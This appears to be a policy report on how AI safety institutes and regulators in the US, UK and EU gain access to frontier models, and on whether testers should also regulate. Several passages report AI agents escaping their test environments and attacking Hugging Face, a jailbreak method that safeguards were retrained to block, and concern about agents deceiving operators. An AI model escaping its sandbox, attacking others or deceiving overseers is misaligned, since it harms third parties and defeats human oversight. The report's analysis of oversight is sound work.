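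Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department privately tells a company that certain exports need a licence. The department has regularly sent such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Lutnick's letter cited two legal grounds. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations allows a licence requirement when goods or technology might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

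Both grounds are open to challenge. The rule on military intelligence concerns particular countries, but the letter covered every foreign person. The letter also treated remote use of a model as an export, although the department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that many lawmakers thought it lacked that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive. Mayer Brown does accept that the models' reported offensive capabilities gave the government a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services.

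The dispute was over whether the Amazon method gave attackers anything they could not get elsewhere, a factual question that a government tester should be able to help settle. Anthropic said it did not, because less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same software flaws in its tests. Anthropic had an interest in that answer. David Sacks, who had served as Trump's AI czar, said Anthropic had prioritized keeping its consumer model available over safety when officials asked it to fix the problem, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions*.

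CAISI had apparently tested the model days before it went offline, and its then director, Chris Fall, was reportedly briefed on the model's capabilities. But according to Transformer, the tests seem to have had little influence on the outcome. The Commerce Department, CAISI's parent, had formal authority over the decision, but Transformer describes the decision as the result of a struggle between people with access to the president, including Sacks, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and several business leaders.

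The department lifted the licence requirement in two steps. On 26 June it exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the requirement for Mythos. In a second letter, on 30 June, it said a licence was "no longer required" for either model, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Lutnick said the government had spent the intervening weeks making sure Fable had "alignment" with American interests, according to Bove (2026) in Fortune.

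By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the Amazon method in over 99% of cases but also rejects harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI had stopped publishing its assessments that month, so the company's statement is the only public account of what the researchers concluded.

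The White House dealt with OpenAI more informally. In late June two of its offices asked the company to initially limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of government-approved partners, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Axios called it the first time the government had made such a request to an American company before a launch. OpenAI agreed to a limited release. Transformer reports that CAISI was again peripheral.

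### How AISI lost access to American models

In September the White House also influenced which foreign testers could see American models. When Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, it had left AISI out of its pre-release tests for the first time. Later that month Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to share new models with AISI until US authorities had tested them. The models reportedly affected were Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, all launched on 22 September, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.

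The more detailed reports describe a request by the administration to restrict access for testers outside the United States, and none identifies a legal order behind it. Infosecurity Magazine later wrote that the administration had "blocked" this access. A senior official told Politico that the White House wanted to secure American systems before companies shared the models with partners, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*.

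The same official said this had been the policy for "every new frontier model". That seems to conflict with AISI's earlier access, since AISI had helped test Fable's safeguards before the June launch and tested GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI released it to the public. The policy may have been newer than the official suggested, or it may have allowed AISI access once the Americans had finished.

| Model | What is known about AISI's access |
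|---|---|
| Fable 5 | Tested the safeguards before the June launch, according to Anthropic |
| Mythos 5.1 | No access before release; AISI's director confirmed this to a parliamentary committee |
| GPT-6 Astra | Tested before public release, according to AISI's director |
| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Reportedly withheld at the White House's request; neither company responded to ITPro before publication |
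| Gemini 4 Argon | A minister confirmed on 12 October that testing was under way |

Anthropic and OpenAI could in principle have refused the request. But Lutnick had shown in June that the government was prepared to treat a foreigner's use of a model as an export, and AISI's staff work for a foreign government. The companies' lawyers very likely considered this, although neither company has said so publicly.

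On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its position. The White House, Anthropic and OpenAI did not immediately comment, according to The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* links the reversal to lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan.

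Narayan confirmed the next day that AISI was testing "the latest generation of models", but he named only Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He did not say whether AISI had also received the models that Anthropic and OpenAI had reportedly withheld. According to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, he said of Britain's position that a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

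### What gives a tester leverage

Developers cooperate partly because skilled testers are useful to them. AISI has about 100 employees from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, and they find weaknesses that developers want to fix before criminals discover them. According to Transformer, the documents that OpenAI published with GPT-5.6 and that Anthropic published with Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by AISI and none found by CAISI. CAISI also has respected researchers, but its staff is less than a third the size of AISI's.

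A testing body's expertise influences developers most when the remedy puts little burden on them. A developer will usually welcome a report that leads to a better classifier, but a finding that calls for a three-month delay is much less welcome, especially if a competitor is about to launch.

Developers can buy expertise more easily than classified knowledge, but the secrecy around that knowledge can keep testers from persuading a company that disagrees with them. Anthropic complained in June that Lutnick's letter gave no specific details of the danger, and that officials had described the jailbreak to it only verbally. A developer can obey an order without those details, but it has little information to act on if the government only asks for a fix.

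Developers' concern for their reputations also gives testers some influence. When Anthropic defended Fable, it cited the hours that AISI and the US government had spent attacking the safeguards. A company that wants to make such claims has to give government testers access. This influence weakens if the public never learns which companies refused or what the testers found.

Governments can also use their purchasing to put pressure on developers. They could buy only models that their own testers have examined, and a company with large public contracts would find it expensive to refuse testing. In February 2026 the Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, according to Just Security. That power belonged to the department, not to CAISI. Procurement helps a testing body only if the officials who buy AI systems make its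 tests a condition of sale.

The threat of legislation may be the strongest incentive for companies to cooperate, since they often accept voluntary checks in the hope of avoiding stricter mandatory ones. The threat has to be credible, however, and the September accord says only that it may make sense "over time" to put its commitments into law. In Britain, some parliamentarians want to give AISI legal powers of access, and that prospect could make developers more willing to cooperate. The AI Office needs such threats less because it can already demand access under the AI Act.

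In both episodes of 2026, people outside the testing bodies held the strongest forms of pressure. AISI's expertise did not help when the White House asked developers to deny it access, and it regained access after a minister intervened. Transformer points out that no one in the federal government has a legal duty to listen to CAISI, and neither do the companies.

### Why open-weight models need no permission

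Testers can avoid this dependence when a developer publishes a model's weights, because they can download the weights and run the model on their own computers. The Chinese company DeepSeek releases its models this way, so CAISI was able to evaluate three of them in 2025 without the company's consent. AISI also tests open models to understand how capabilities spread beyond the leading companies, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

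Open models give testers better access in some respects than a voluntary agreement does. The developer cannot see the test questions, cut off the testers or replace the model partway through. Testers can retrain the model to remove its safeguards, as an attacker could, and other researchers can repeat the work on exactly the same version. The main practical cost is hardware, since the largest open models need a lot of it.

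Testers who download the weights still lack the training data and internal documents unless the developer supplies them. The developer's own service may also have extra filters or use a different version of the model, so a test of the downloaded model may not show what the service's customers get.

The bigger limitation is that a government needs the developer's permission to test an open-weight model before publication, as it does with any other model. Early testing would be especially valuable for open-weight models because a developer cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded. Yet according to GigaLaw's *White House to Exclude Review of Some AI Models for Security Risks*, White House officials told AI companies that they planned to review only closed models, whose developers keep the weights to themselves. If the officials keep to that plan, government testers will get open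 models at the same time as everyone else, unless a developer offers them earlier.

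## Legal powers to demand access and information

Developers can legally refuse access to AISI or CAISI, but since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine those that refuse access to the AI Office. In May 2026, the Commission still relied on developers to grant access voluntarily. According to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*, OpenAI had offered access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, while "four to five meetings" with Anthropic had not led to access to its Mythos model.

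The AI Act sets out the new powers in Articles 90 to 94 and the fines in Article 101. Some articles name the Commission and others the AI Office, but the office does most of the work in either case.

### What can start an inquiry

The act places its heaviest duties on providers of models with "systemic risk", the most capable models, which could cause serious harm to health, safety, fundamental rights or society across the EU. It presumes that a model is this capable if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

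The European Commission recruited 60 independent experts for a scientific panel that watches for such risks. The panel may send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or belongs in the systemic-risk class, according to the European Commission's *Article 90*. The alert must describe the facts, give the panel's reasons and identify a contact at the provider. Before acting on it, the AI Office must inform the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives.

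An alert does not oblige the AI Office to investigate or the provider to do anything, so the provider has no right to a hearing at this stage. If the Commission later classifies the model as posing systemic risk, the provider can argue against that decision.

The Commission can also begin without an alert. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that a company that builds products on another company's model may lodge a complaint. The AI Office has also set up a tool for whistleblowers, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

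### Requests for documents and information

The Commission may ask for the documents that the act requires providers to keep, and for anything else it needs to check compliance. All providers must keep technical documentation. Providers of systemic-risk models must also evaluate them, reduce the risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents.

The European Commission's *Article 91* requires a request for information to state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information wanted, set a deadline and warn of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A provider's lawyers may reply on its behalf, but the provider remains responsible for what they send.

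Mätzler reports that the AI Office headed its first requests "Simple request for information". Under EU competition law, a company may ignore a simple request but must answer a formal decision. Article 91 of the AI Act makes no such distinction, and Article 101 allows fines for failing to comply with a request. Mondaq accordingly describes the requests to model providers as legally binding. A provider that ignored a request because of its heading would take a considerable risk.

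Article 91 has no procedure for objecting, although a provider can give reasons and ask for more time. The provider could also ask the EU courts to annul a binding request. In 2016 the Court of Justice annulled the Commission's demands for information from several cement makers because the Commission had not explained clearly enough what it suspected. Those were competition cases, but the AI Office would be wise to consider them when drafting its questions.

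### Evaluations with access to the model

The European Commission's *Article 92* allows the AI Office to evaluate a model for two purposes after consulting the AI Board. The Office can check whether the provider is complying with the AI Act, but only if the information it obtained under Article 91 is insufficient. It can also investigate the systemic risks of a model classed as posing them, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel, without first requesting documents.

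A request for access must state its legal basis, purpose and reasons, set a deadline and warn of the fines for refusal. The AI Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" to discuss the provider's own tests and safeguards. This step is optional, so a provider cannot delay access by insisting on it.

The details are in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August. The Commission must specify in a formal decision which parts of the model it wants to examine, and by what technical means. It may ask for:

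- the model's weights and source code;
- the computers that host the model;
- tools to inspect and change the system's state while testers interact with it;
- every level of access that the provider's own employees have.

The Commission can set minimum speeds so that a provider cannot grant access but make the model too slow to test. It can also make the provider switch off logs that would reveal what the testers did and asked.

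Outside experts may carry out the evaluation. The Commission can choose them from the scientific panel, through an open call or by ordinary procurement. It must consider whether they share owners, managers, staff or resources with a provider, and whether they have had contracts with any provider in at least the previous 12 months. The provider may object to an expert, but the Commission may dismiss the expert in response only if the objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert fails the act's criteria.

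Article 94, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94*, also gives providers general procedural rights. These rights come from a product-safety law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), which requires an authority to give the exact grounds for a decision and tell the company how to challenge it. Except in urgent cases, the company must also have at least 10 working days to respond before the authority decides. These rules appear to apply to decisions on access, in which case a provider would normally have two weeks' warning before an evaluation.

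The AI Office has wider investigative powers over some finished products than over the models inside them. When a company builds an AI system on its own model, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, the office can inspect the company's premises and interview people there about the system, according to Mondaq. Articles 91 and 92, which cover inquiries into models, do not mention inspections or interviews. An inquiry into a model therefore depends on documents, written answers and the access that the Commission specifies.

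### Changes, restrictions and recall

If the Commission finds a problem, it can request three kinds of measure, according to the European Commission's *Article 93*:

- steps to comply with the duties that apply to all providers, such as keeping documentation;
- steps to reduce a systemic risk, if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern";
- restricting the model's availability, withdrawing it from the market or recalling it.

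The Commission cannot use the second kind of measure without the evaluation. The third kind is the most severe, but the article requires only that it be "necessary and appropriate". EU courts would still expect the measure to be proportionate to the danger.

The Commission can fine a provider that does not comply with such a request. The provider can contest the requested measure at a hearing beforehand or in court afterwards. During a structured dialogue, it can also offer its own plan for reducing a systemic risk. The Commission may then make that plan binding and close the matter, which would often be quicker than a legal dispute.

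The implementing regulation lets the Commission order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. The Commission needs only a preliminary finding that the provider has broken the act and an urgent risk of serious harm. A provider could challenge the power itself by arguing that the Commission may fill in the details of a law but may not add to its own powers. The Commission wrote this power into its own procedural rules, while Article 93 provides only for requests.

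### How large a fine can be

The Commission may fine a provider that breaks the act intentionally or negligently. Grounds for a fine include withholding information, supplying misleading information, refusing access for an evaluation and ignoring a requested measure. The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum at 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher.

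The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of the previous year's turnover, whichever is larger. The two amounts are equal at a turnover of €500 million.

| Turnover in the previous year | 3% of turnover | Maximum fine | Maximum fine as a share of turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| €200 million | €6 million | €15 million | 7.5% |
| €500 million | €15 million | €15 million | 3% |
| €20 billion | €600 million | €600 million | 3% |

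The rule can therefore allow a larger fine, relative to size, for a small provider. For any provider with turnover above €500 million, the maximum equals about 11 days of the previous year's turnover. For a fast-growing company, that is an even smaller share of current turnover. If a provider's turnover rose from €5 billion to €20 billion, the maximum would be €150 million, or 0.75% of its current turnover. Some developers might pay that to avoid delaying an important launch, although they would still be bound by the duty they had broken.

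These figures are maximums. The Commission must consider how serious the breach was, how long it lasted, and any commitments the provider made.

Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply, which may run to 50 pages plus evidence. The provider can then ask to see the Commission's file. Documents containing other companies' secrets normally go only to the provider's outside lawyers and technical experts, under strict conditions. The Commission has five years from the breach to impose a fine. Each investigative step restarts this period, up to a limit of ten years plus any time spent in court.

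A provider that loses can take the case to the EU's General Court and then appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. Article 101 gives the EU courts "unlimited jurisdiction" over fines, so judges can replace the Commission's figure with their own, including a higher one. This gives a provider some reason to hesitate before appealing.

### What the Commission has used so far

The Commission began by sending requests for information, which Mätzler dates to 24 August and Mondaq to 29 August. The earlier date is more likely because Mätzler's firm represents model providers and 29 August was a Saturday.

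Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen said in TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* that about 10 companies with the most advanced models received requests about safety, and about 20 received requests about copyright and training data. Mondaq puts the copyright group at more than 30, but dpa's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) gives that figure for all the requests together, which fits Virkkunen's numbers better. The recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies.

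The safety questions covered security, monitoring after release and the use of outside evaluators. Virkkunen somewhat oversimplified in calling outside testing an obligation under the act for very capable models. The act requires providers of systemic-risk models to evaluate them, but the detailed expectation that outsiders take part comes from a code of practice, which companies may sign to show that they comply. Companies that have not signed can try to show compliance in another way.

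On 11 September, a journalist asked the Commission about the incidents in which OpenAI's agents had escaped their test environments. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier replied that the Commission could, in extreme cases, "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

The Commission then sent OpenAI and Anthropic more specific questions about how many incidents had occurred, which models were involved and whether any had affected Europe. Virkkunen said these questions went out on 6 November, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), although Bloomberg's sources said October. The replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*.

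Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites people familiar with the matter as saying that formal proceedings may follow in December or January. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. It has not announced a compulsory evaluation, restriction or fine under these powers, so the stronger ones remain untested.

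A case against either company would raise difficult legal questions, including whether the act covers what happens inside a developer's test environment. The act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, but Article 55 requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks that arise from a model's development as well as its use. Bloomberg's sources say the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Whether the act covers test environments would also affect whether the AI Office can demand access to models before release.

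Timing may also affect whether the Commission can fine OpenAI. Providers have had duties under the act since August 2025, but the Commission's power to fine them began only in August 2026, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, so OpenAI could argue that the Commission may not fine it for conduct that ended before the power existed. The Commission would have a stronger case over any breach that continued into August, or over a misleading answer to its questions.

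### A Senate bill for compulsory testing in the United States

Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, proposed a much blunter bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, in September 2025. It would require the Energy Department to set up a testing programme within 90 days of enactment. The department runs the national laboratories that design nuclear weapons, so it already has supercomputers and staff with security clearances.

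The bill covers systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Their developers would have to take part in the programme and, on request, hand over code, training data, model weights and details of how they trained the system. Nobody could deploy such a system commercially without complying. The penalty for a violation would be at least $1 million a day.

The American penalty has a minimum that rises each day, while the EU penalty has a maximum that depends on the developer's size. At exactly $1 million a day, a developer with annual revenue of $200 million would owe a full year's revenue after 200 days. A developer with annual revenue of $20 billion would owe $365 million after a year, or about 1.8% of its revenue. For the larger company, the ban on deployment would matter far more than the financial penalty.

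Once a developer had taken part in the tests and supplied what the department asked for, it could deploy its system even if the results were alarming. The department would report its findings to the developer and propose a permanent system of oversight to Congress, which would have to decide what should follow a bad result. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

The bill also leaves out most of the procedure in the EU rules. It neither lists what a request must contain nor provides for a hearing before the daily penalties begin. Developers would have to rely on general American administrative law and the courts. Like the House bills, the bill will lapse in January unless it passes first.

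### What NIST can demand after a building collapses

NIST cannot compel AI companies to provide anything, although it can legally require people to hand over evidence when it investigates a building failure. Congress gave it that power in the National Construction Safety Team Act of 2002, after the World Trade Center collapsed. The engineers who first studied the collapse had struggled to get the building plans, and scrapyards had already recycled much of the steel.

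The act lets NIST's director send a team after a building failure that killed many people or could have. The team should arrive within 48 hours if practicable. Its members may enter the site, inspect records, and take and test materials. The director can also sign subpoenas, which legally require people to testify or hand over evidence. If someone disobeys a subpoena, a federal court can order them to comply and punish them if they still refuse.

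The team must establish the likely technical cause of the failure, assess the evacuation and emergency response, and recommend improvements to building codes. It cannot change the codes or penalise a builder. No one can use its report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages over the failure, so engineers can speak frankly with less risk. NIST used the act after a nightclub fire in Rhode Island in 2003 and after the collapse of an apartment tower in Surfside, Florida, in 2021.

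The NIST director, who is also responsible for CAISI, can subpoena a contractor's records after an office tower collapses. But if an AI agent breaks out of a test and attacks another company, CAISI can only ask the developer for its logs. The construction law shows that Congress has been willing to give NIST compulsory powers without making it a regulator. A similar law for AI incidents would be a smaller step than the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, but it would apply only after something had gone wrong and would not give CAISI access to a model before release.

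### Staff, candour and time

The AI Office needs people who can use its legal powers. Virkkunen told TVN24 that advanced models had become harder to evaluate and that the work needed a high level of talent and expertise. The office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support its testing. It is also asking outside experts how to conduct embedded evaluations, in which evaluators work within a developer's organization, according to the European Commission's *Call for participants*.

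The Commission can hire outside evaluators, but many of the best-qualified testing firms earn money from the developers. Applying its independence test strictly would rule out some of the people it most needs, while applying it loosely would give a provider grounds to challenge the evaluation.

Fines also do little to make a company candid. The Commission can punish a false answer only if it discovers that the answer is false, and a company can answer every question accurately without mentioning a problem nobody asked about. Providers of systemic-risk models must report serious incidents unprompted, but Virkkunen admitted that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press. She added that companies were sometimes unaware of what their own agents were doing, as ECO reports, and a company cannot disclose information it does not have, even when the law requires it to answer. AISI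 can sometimes learn more from a friendly conversation with a developer's engineers than the AI Office learns from a reply checked by lawyers.

The Commission can set a deadline for access, but companies release new models much faster than a legal case proceeds. Anthropic and OpenAI launched at least four new models in the three months between the first requests on 24 August and the replies to the follow-up questions on 24 November. If formal proceedings begin in January, six months after the attack on Hugging Face, the evaluators may have to study models that the companies have already replaced.

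## Whether the tester should also be the regulator

The AI Office evaluates models and penalises the companies that provide them. British parliamentarians and members of Congress are debating whether their own testing bodies should do both jobs. The debate concerns three powers: seeing a model, deciding how much risk is acceptable, and stopping a company from training or releasing it. A law could give each power to a different body.

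### Two British committees and their designs

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) sets out the fullest plan for a separate regulator. The committee's 11 MPs, most of them from the governing Labour Party, published it on 18 November, five weeks after their first hearing, and plan more reports. They found that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that AISI gets access to models before release, that companies disclose incidents, or that anyone acts when the government's testers and a company disagree about safety. A legal right of access would not solve the last problem, because AISI could judge a model dangerous and still be unable to stop the company from releasing it.

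The committee would divide the work between ministers, AISI and a new regulator, according to SCL, a British association for technology lawyers. Ministers would decide which risks society should accept, because they answer to Parliament. AISI would supply the technical evidence. The regulator would enforce the limits, with powers to:

- require independent verification of a developer's safety claims;
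- pause high-risk training and testing;
- delay or prohibit deployment;
- suspend a service if nobody can control its risks.

Developers of high-risk systems would also have to give independent evaluators meaningful access, and a material change in a system would trigger a new assessment. The committee wants the government to introduce a bill in the next parliamentary session.

The power to pause training would be limited because, as the committee acknowledges, American and Chinese companies develop most of the leading models outside Britain's jurisdiction. A British regulator could keep a model off the British market, but it would struggle to stop a training run in Texas unless the company valued its British business enough to obey.

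The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published on 14 September, covers AI's effects on people in hiring, policing and public services as well as frontier models. The committee, whose members come from both Houses of Parliament, wants a single statutory body to oversee AI in every sector. According to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*, the body would have the power to test systems itself, approve high-risk uses in advance, ban launches, order withdrawals from the market and punish companies that break its codes of practice.

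The same committee would put AISI on a statutory footing and require developers of powerful models to submit new models to it. Britain would then have two government testers, only one of which could act on its results. Parliament would have to decide whether the new body could rely on AISI's findings or had to repeat the tests.

One of the committee's recommendations would prohibit the development of very powerful systems that risk widespread and serious harm, including those with the "capacity to evade effective human control", as Rijo (2026) reports in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*. Under such a ban, if AISI found that capacity in a model, its finding would be evidence that the developer had broken the law. A developer that expected this would have little reason to share anything with AISI voluntarily.

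Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026), lawyers at the firm Brabners, doubt in *AI & Human Rights* that one regulator could cover every sector. They warn that officials who lack specialist knowledge of fields such as healthcare and law could take a one-size-fits-all approach. This is a fair objection to the human rights committee's plan, but it is much weaker against a regulator that supervises a handful of frontier developers, because those companies pose similar technical problems however their customers use the models.

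### Powers for AISI in the cyber security bill

Lord Tarassenko, an Oxford engineering professor who sits in the Lords without a party, has proposed changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. His amendments 12, 85 and 86 concern statutory powers for AISI, according to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*. Because the bill is already before Parliament, he doesn't have to wait for a dedicated AI bill, which ministers might never introduce.

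The disadvantage is that the bill covers only 12 sectors of national infrastructure, and its main duties fall on organisations that must defend their networks. An AI developer outside those sectors can still be the source of an attack on those networks. Lord Birt, another peer, has proposed a single Office for Cyber Resilience that could recommend adding sectors as new threats emerge. Mondaq reports that the government rejects the single-regulator model.

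The bill was still in the Lords in October. Peers can pass an amendment against the government's wishes, but the government's majority in the Commons can remove it. Lord Tarassenko's proposals therefore depend on persuading ministers to accept them, or on pressing ministers to offer an alternative.

### The British government's position

In the July 2024 King's Speech, the new Labour government promised to seek legislation placing requirements on developers of the most powerful models. More than two years later, it had not introduced a dedicated bill.

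In 2025 ministers told Parliament that existing regulators should deal with most AI systems at the point of use. Kanishka Narayan, then a junior minister, similarly described AISI to the human rights committee as a complement to the regulators, according to the UK Parliament transcript. In May 2026 an MP asked whether voluntary commitments through AISI were enough. The minister replied that regulations already applied at the point of use, and that a new policing act let the government bring unregulated chatbots within its scope, Westminster Brief reports.

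Two months later, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation. The attack exposed the weakness of this answer, because rules that apply when a system is used do little about harm that occurs before it has users.

Narayan went further in his speech of 12 October, saying "We will legislate wherever necessary," according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. He also told developers not to release a system if they could not adequately control its risks, which leaves the decision with them. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, objected that the announcement contained no new regulatory power, timetable or obligation on developers. She said even incident reporting was only under consideration, and might apply to operators of essential services that suffer an attack rather than to AI companies.

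A week later, the government tabled its own amendment to the cyber bill. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the amendment is meant to help the government understand how AI cyber security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. In a critical comment piece, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) describes a new government clause from about the same time more dramatically, as giving the government very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms.

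Both accounts may be right, because a broadly worded clause can serve a narrow stated purpose. Much will depend on the secondary legislation, the detailed rules that ministers plan to make after consulting industry. If those rules allow compulsory tests, ministers will have to decide whether AISI carries them out. They could make AISI part of a regulatory system without holding the debate that the two committees want.

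The government missed its 14 November deadline for replying to the human rights committee. By convention, it has until January to answer the Commons report. Prime Minister Andy Burnham partly indicated his views on 30 November, when he proposed four international safeguards to a committee of senior MPs. According to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards*, they include incident reporting by developers and independent assessment of how well companies manage risks. The four do not include a regulator. Burnham offered companies AISI's help in evaluating their models, so he was still relying on their consent.

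### The American ban on regulatory powers

The U.S. House bill to charter the American center would bar the tester from also being the regulator. Under the 16 June draft, the director would receive no "regulatory, rule-making, or enforcement authority". Under a separate clause, the bill could not be read as granting regulatory power to any other federal, state, local or tribal agency. Existing duties to report information to the government would not change.

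The draft is less strict about the commerce secretary than about the center. It gives the secretary no new enforcement authority but leaves existing authority in place, including the export-control powers that Howard Lutnick used against Anthropic in June. The secretary, who heads the center's department, could therefore still act like a regulator even though the center would not be one.

The draft would also require the director to assess whether companies follow NIST's voluntary standards. This resembles an inspector's work, but a company that did not follow the standards would break no law unless Congress passed another act making them mandatory.

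### Senator Cantwell's framework

Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published a different plan on 7 October. NIST would write safety standards for frontier models, including some for controlling agents that escape test environments. Government and third-party testers would examine the models continuously, and independent auditors would confirm that developers met the standards, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).

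A committee aide said that officials with national security expertise could test whether a model helps design biological or nuclear weapons, while outside firms could test whether agents deceive their operators. This division is sensible because secrecy matters far more for the weapons tests.

Cantwell has not decided who would punish a developer that failed. The aide said the enforcement mechanism would emerge in negotiations and could include civil or criminal penalties. If NIST enforced its own standards, it would become a regulator for the first time in this field, and companies that now help it write voluntary standards would be bargaining over their own legal duties. If another agency or the courts enforced them, NIST could stay closer to its current role.

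The framework goes well beyond the bill on voluntary standards that Cantwell sponsored with Todd Young in February. The Democrats' victory in November puts her in line to chair the committee. She will still need Republican votes, because most bills need 60 votes to get through the Senate and her party has fewer. Trump, who has preferred voluntary arrangements, could veto a bill even if it passed both houses.

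| Design | Who tests | Must developers cooperate? | Who could stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI today | AISI | No | Nobody at AISI |
| Commons committee | AISI and independent evaluators | Yes, for high-risk systems | A separate regulator |
| Human rights committee | A new oversight body and AISI | Yes | The oversight body |
| House bill, June draft | The American center | No | Nobody at the center |
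| Cantwell framework | Government and third parties | Yes, for models under NIST's standards | Undecided |

### The case for separation

The usual argument for not giving testers enforcement powers is that companies will speak more freely to them. An engineer who tells AISI about a worrying result can expect help with it. If AISI could block the launch, the company's lawyers would want to approve what the engineer says first.

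Whether this candour is worth protecting depends on how often companies fix what testers find. Suppose a developer knows of 20 serious weaknesses in a model and would tell a tester with no regulatory power about 15 of them, but a regulator about only nine. If the regulator can force the developer to fix every weakness it discloses, nine get fixed. Disclosure to the tester leads to more fixes only if the developer voluntarily fixes more than nine of the 15, or 60%. These numbers are invented, and the real ones would be hard to find because nobody outside a company can count the weaknesses it conceals.

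Formally separating the tester from the regulator may also protect developers' candour less than supporters hope. CAISI had no power to restrict Fable in June, yet its parent department switched from partner to enforcer within days of CAISI's apparent tests. A developer's lawyers will ask what the testers can do with its information and where else in government that information could go. The House draft's ban on regulatory use of company information addresses part of this concern.

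Taylor (2026) writes in *The UK's AI Security Institute* that AISI keeps Britain in touch with the latest American and Chinese work but is on a "delicate path" as calls for regulation grow. Making AISI a regulator could make companies less open with it and reduce its access to models. A company that now gives AISI a model weeks early might wait until the last permitted day if AISI could stop the launch. The White House might also object more strongly to a foreign regulator than to a foreign laboratory. The risk of losing access is probably the best practical reason for Britain to keep the roles apart, but it matters less to the United States, where most of the companies are based.

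Recruitment is a weaker reason to separate the tester from the regulator. The Commons committee credits AISI's success partly to its access to talent, and some researchers would rather run experiments than prepare evidence for a legal dispute. But medicines regulators employ many scientists, and the power to act on results could attract people frustrated that companies ignore their reports. A separate regulator would also need technical staff to understand AISI's evidence, so the two bodies would compete for the same few people.

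The argument from scientific credibility is stronger. Someone who has approved or banned a model has a reason to slant later evidence about its dangers to support that decision. A regulator must also defend its decisions in court, which makes it awkward to admit doubt. AISI can be more frank. Nation.Cymru's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules* reports that Burnham read MPs a letter in which AISI's staff said they believed AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it, but remained "highly uncertain". That is useful advice to a prime minister, but if a regulator said it, a company's lawyers would use the stated uncertainty against it.

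Supporters of a combined body can reply that courts also make a regulator more careful, because it has to document its methods if it knows a judge will examine them. AISI can keep its methods confidential and answer to nobody for a mistaken result.

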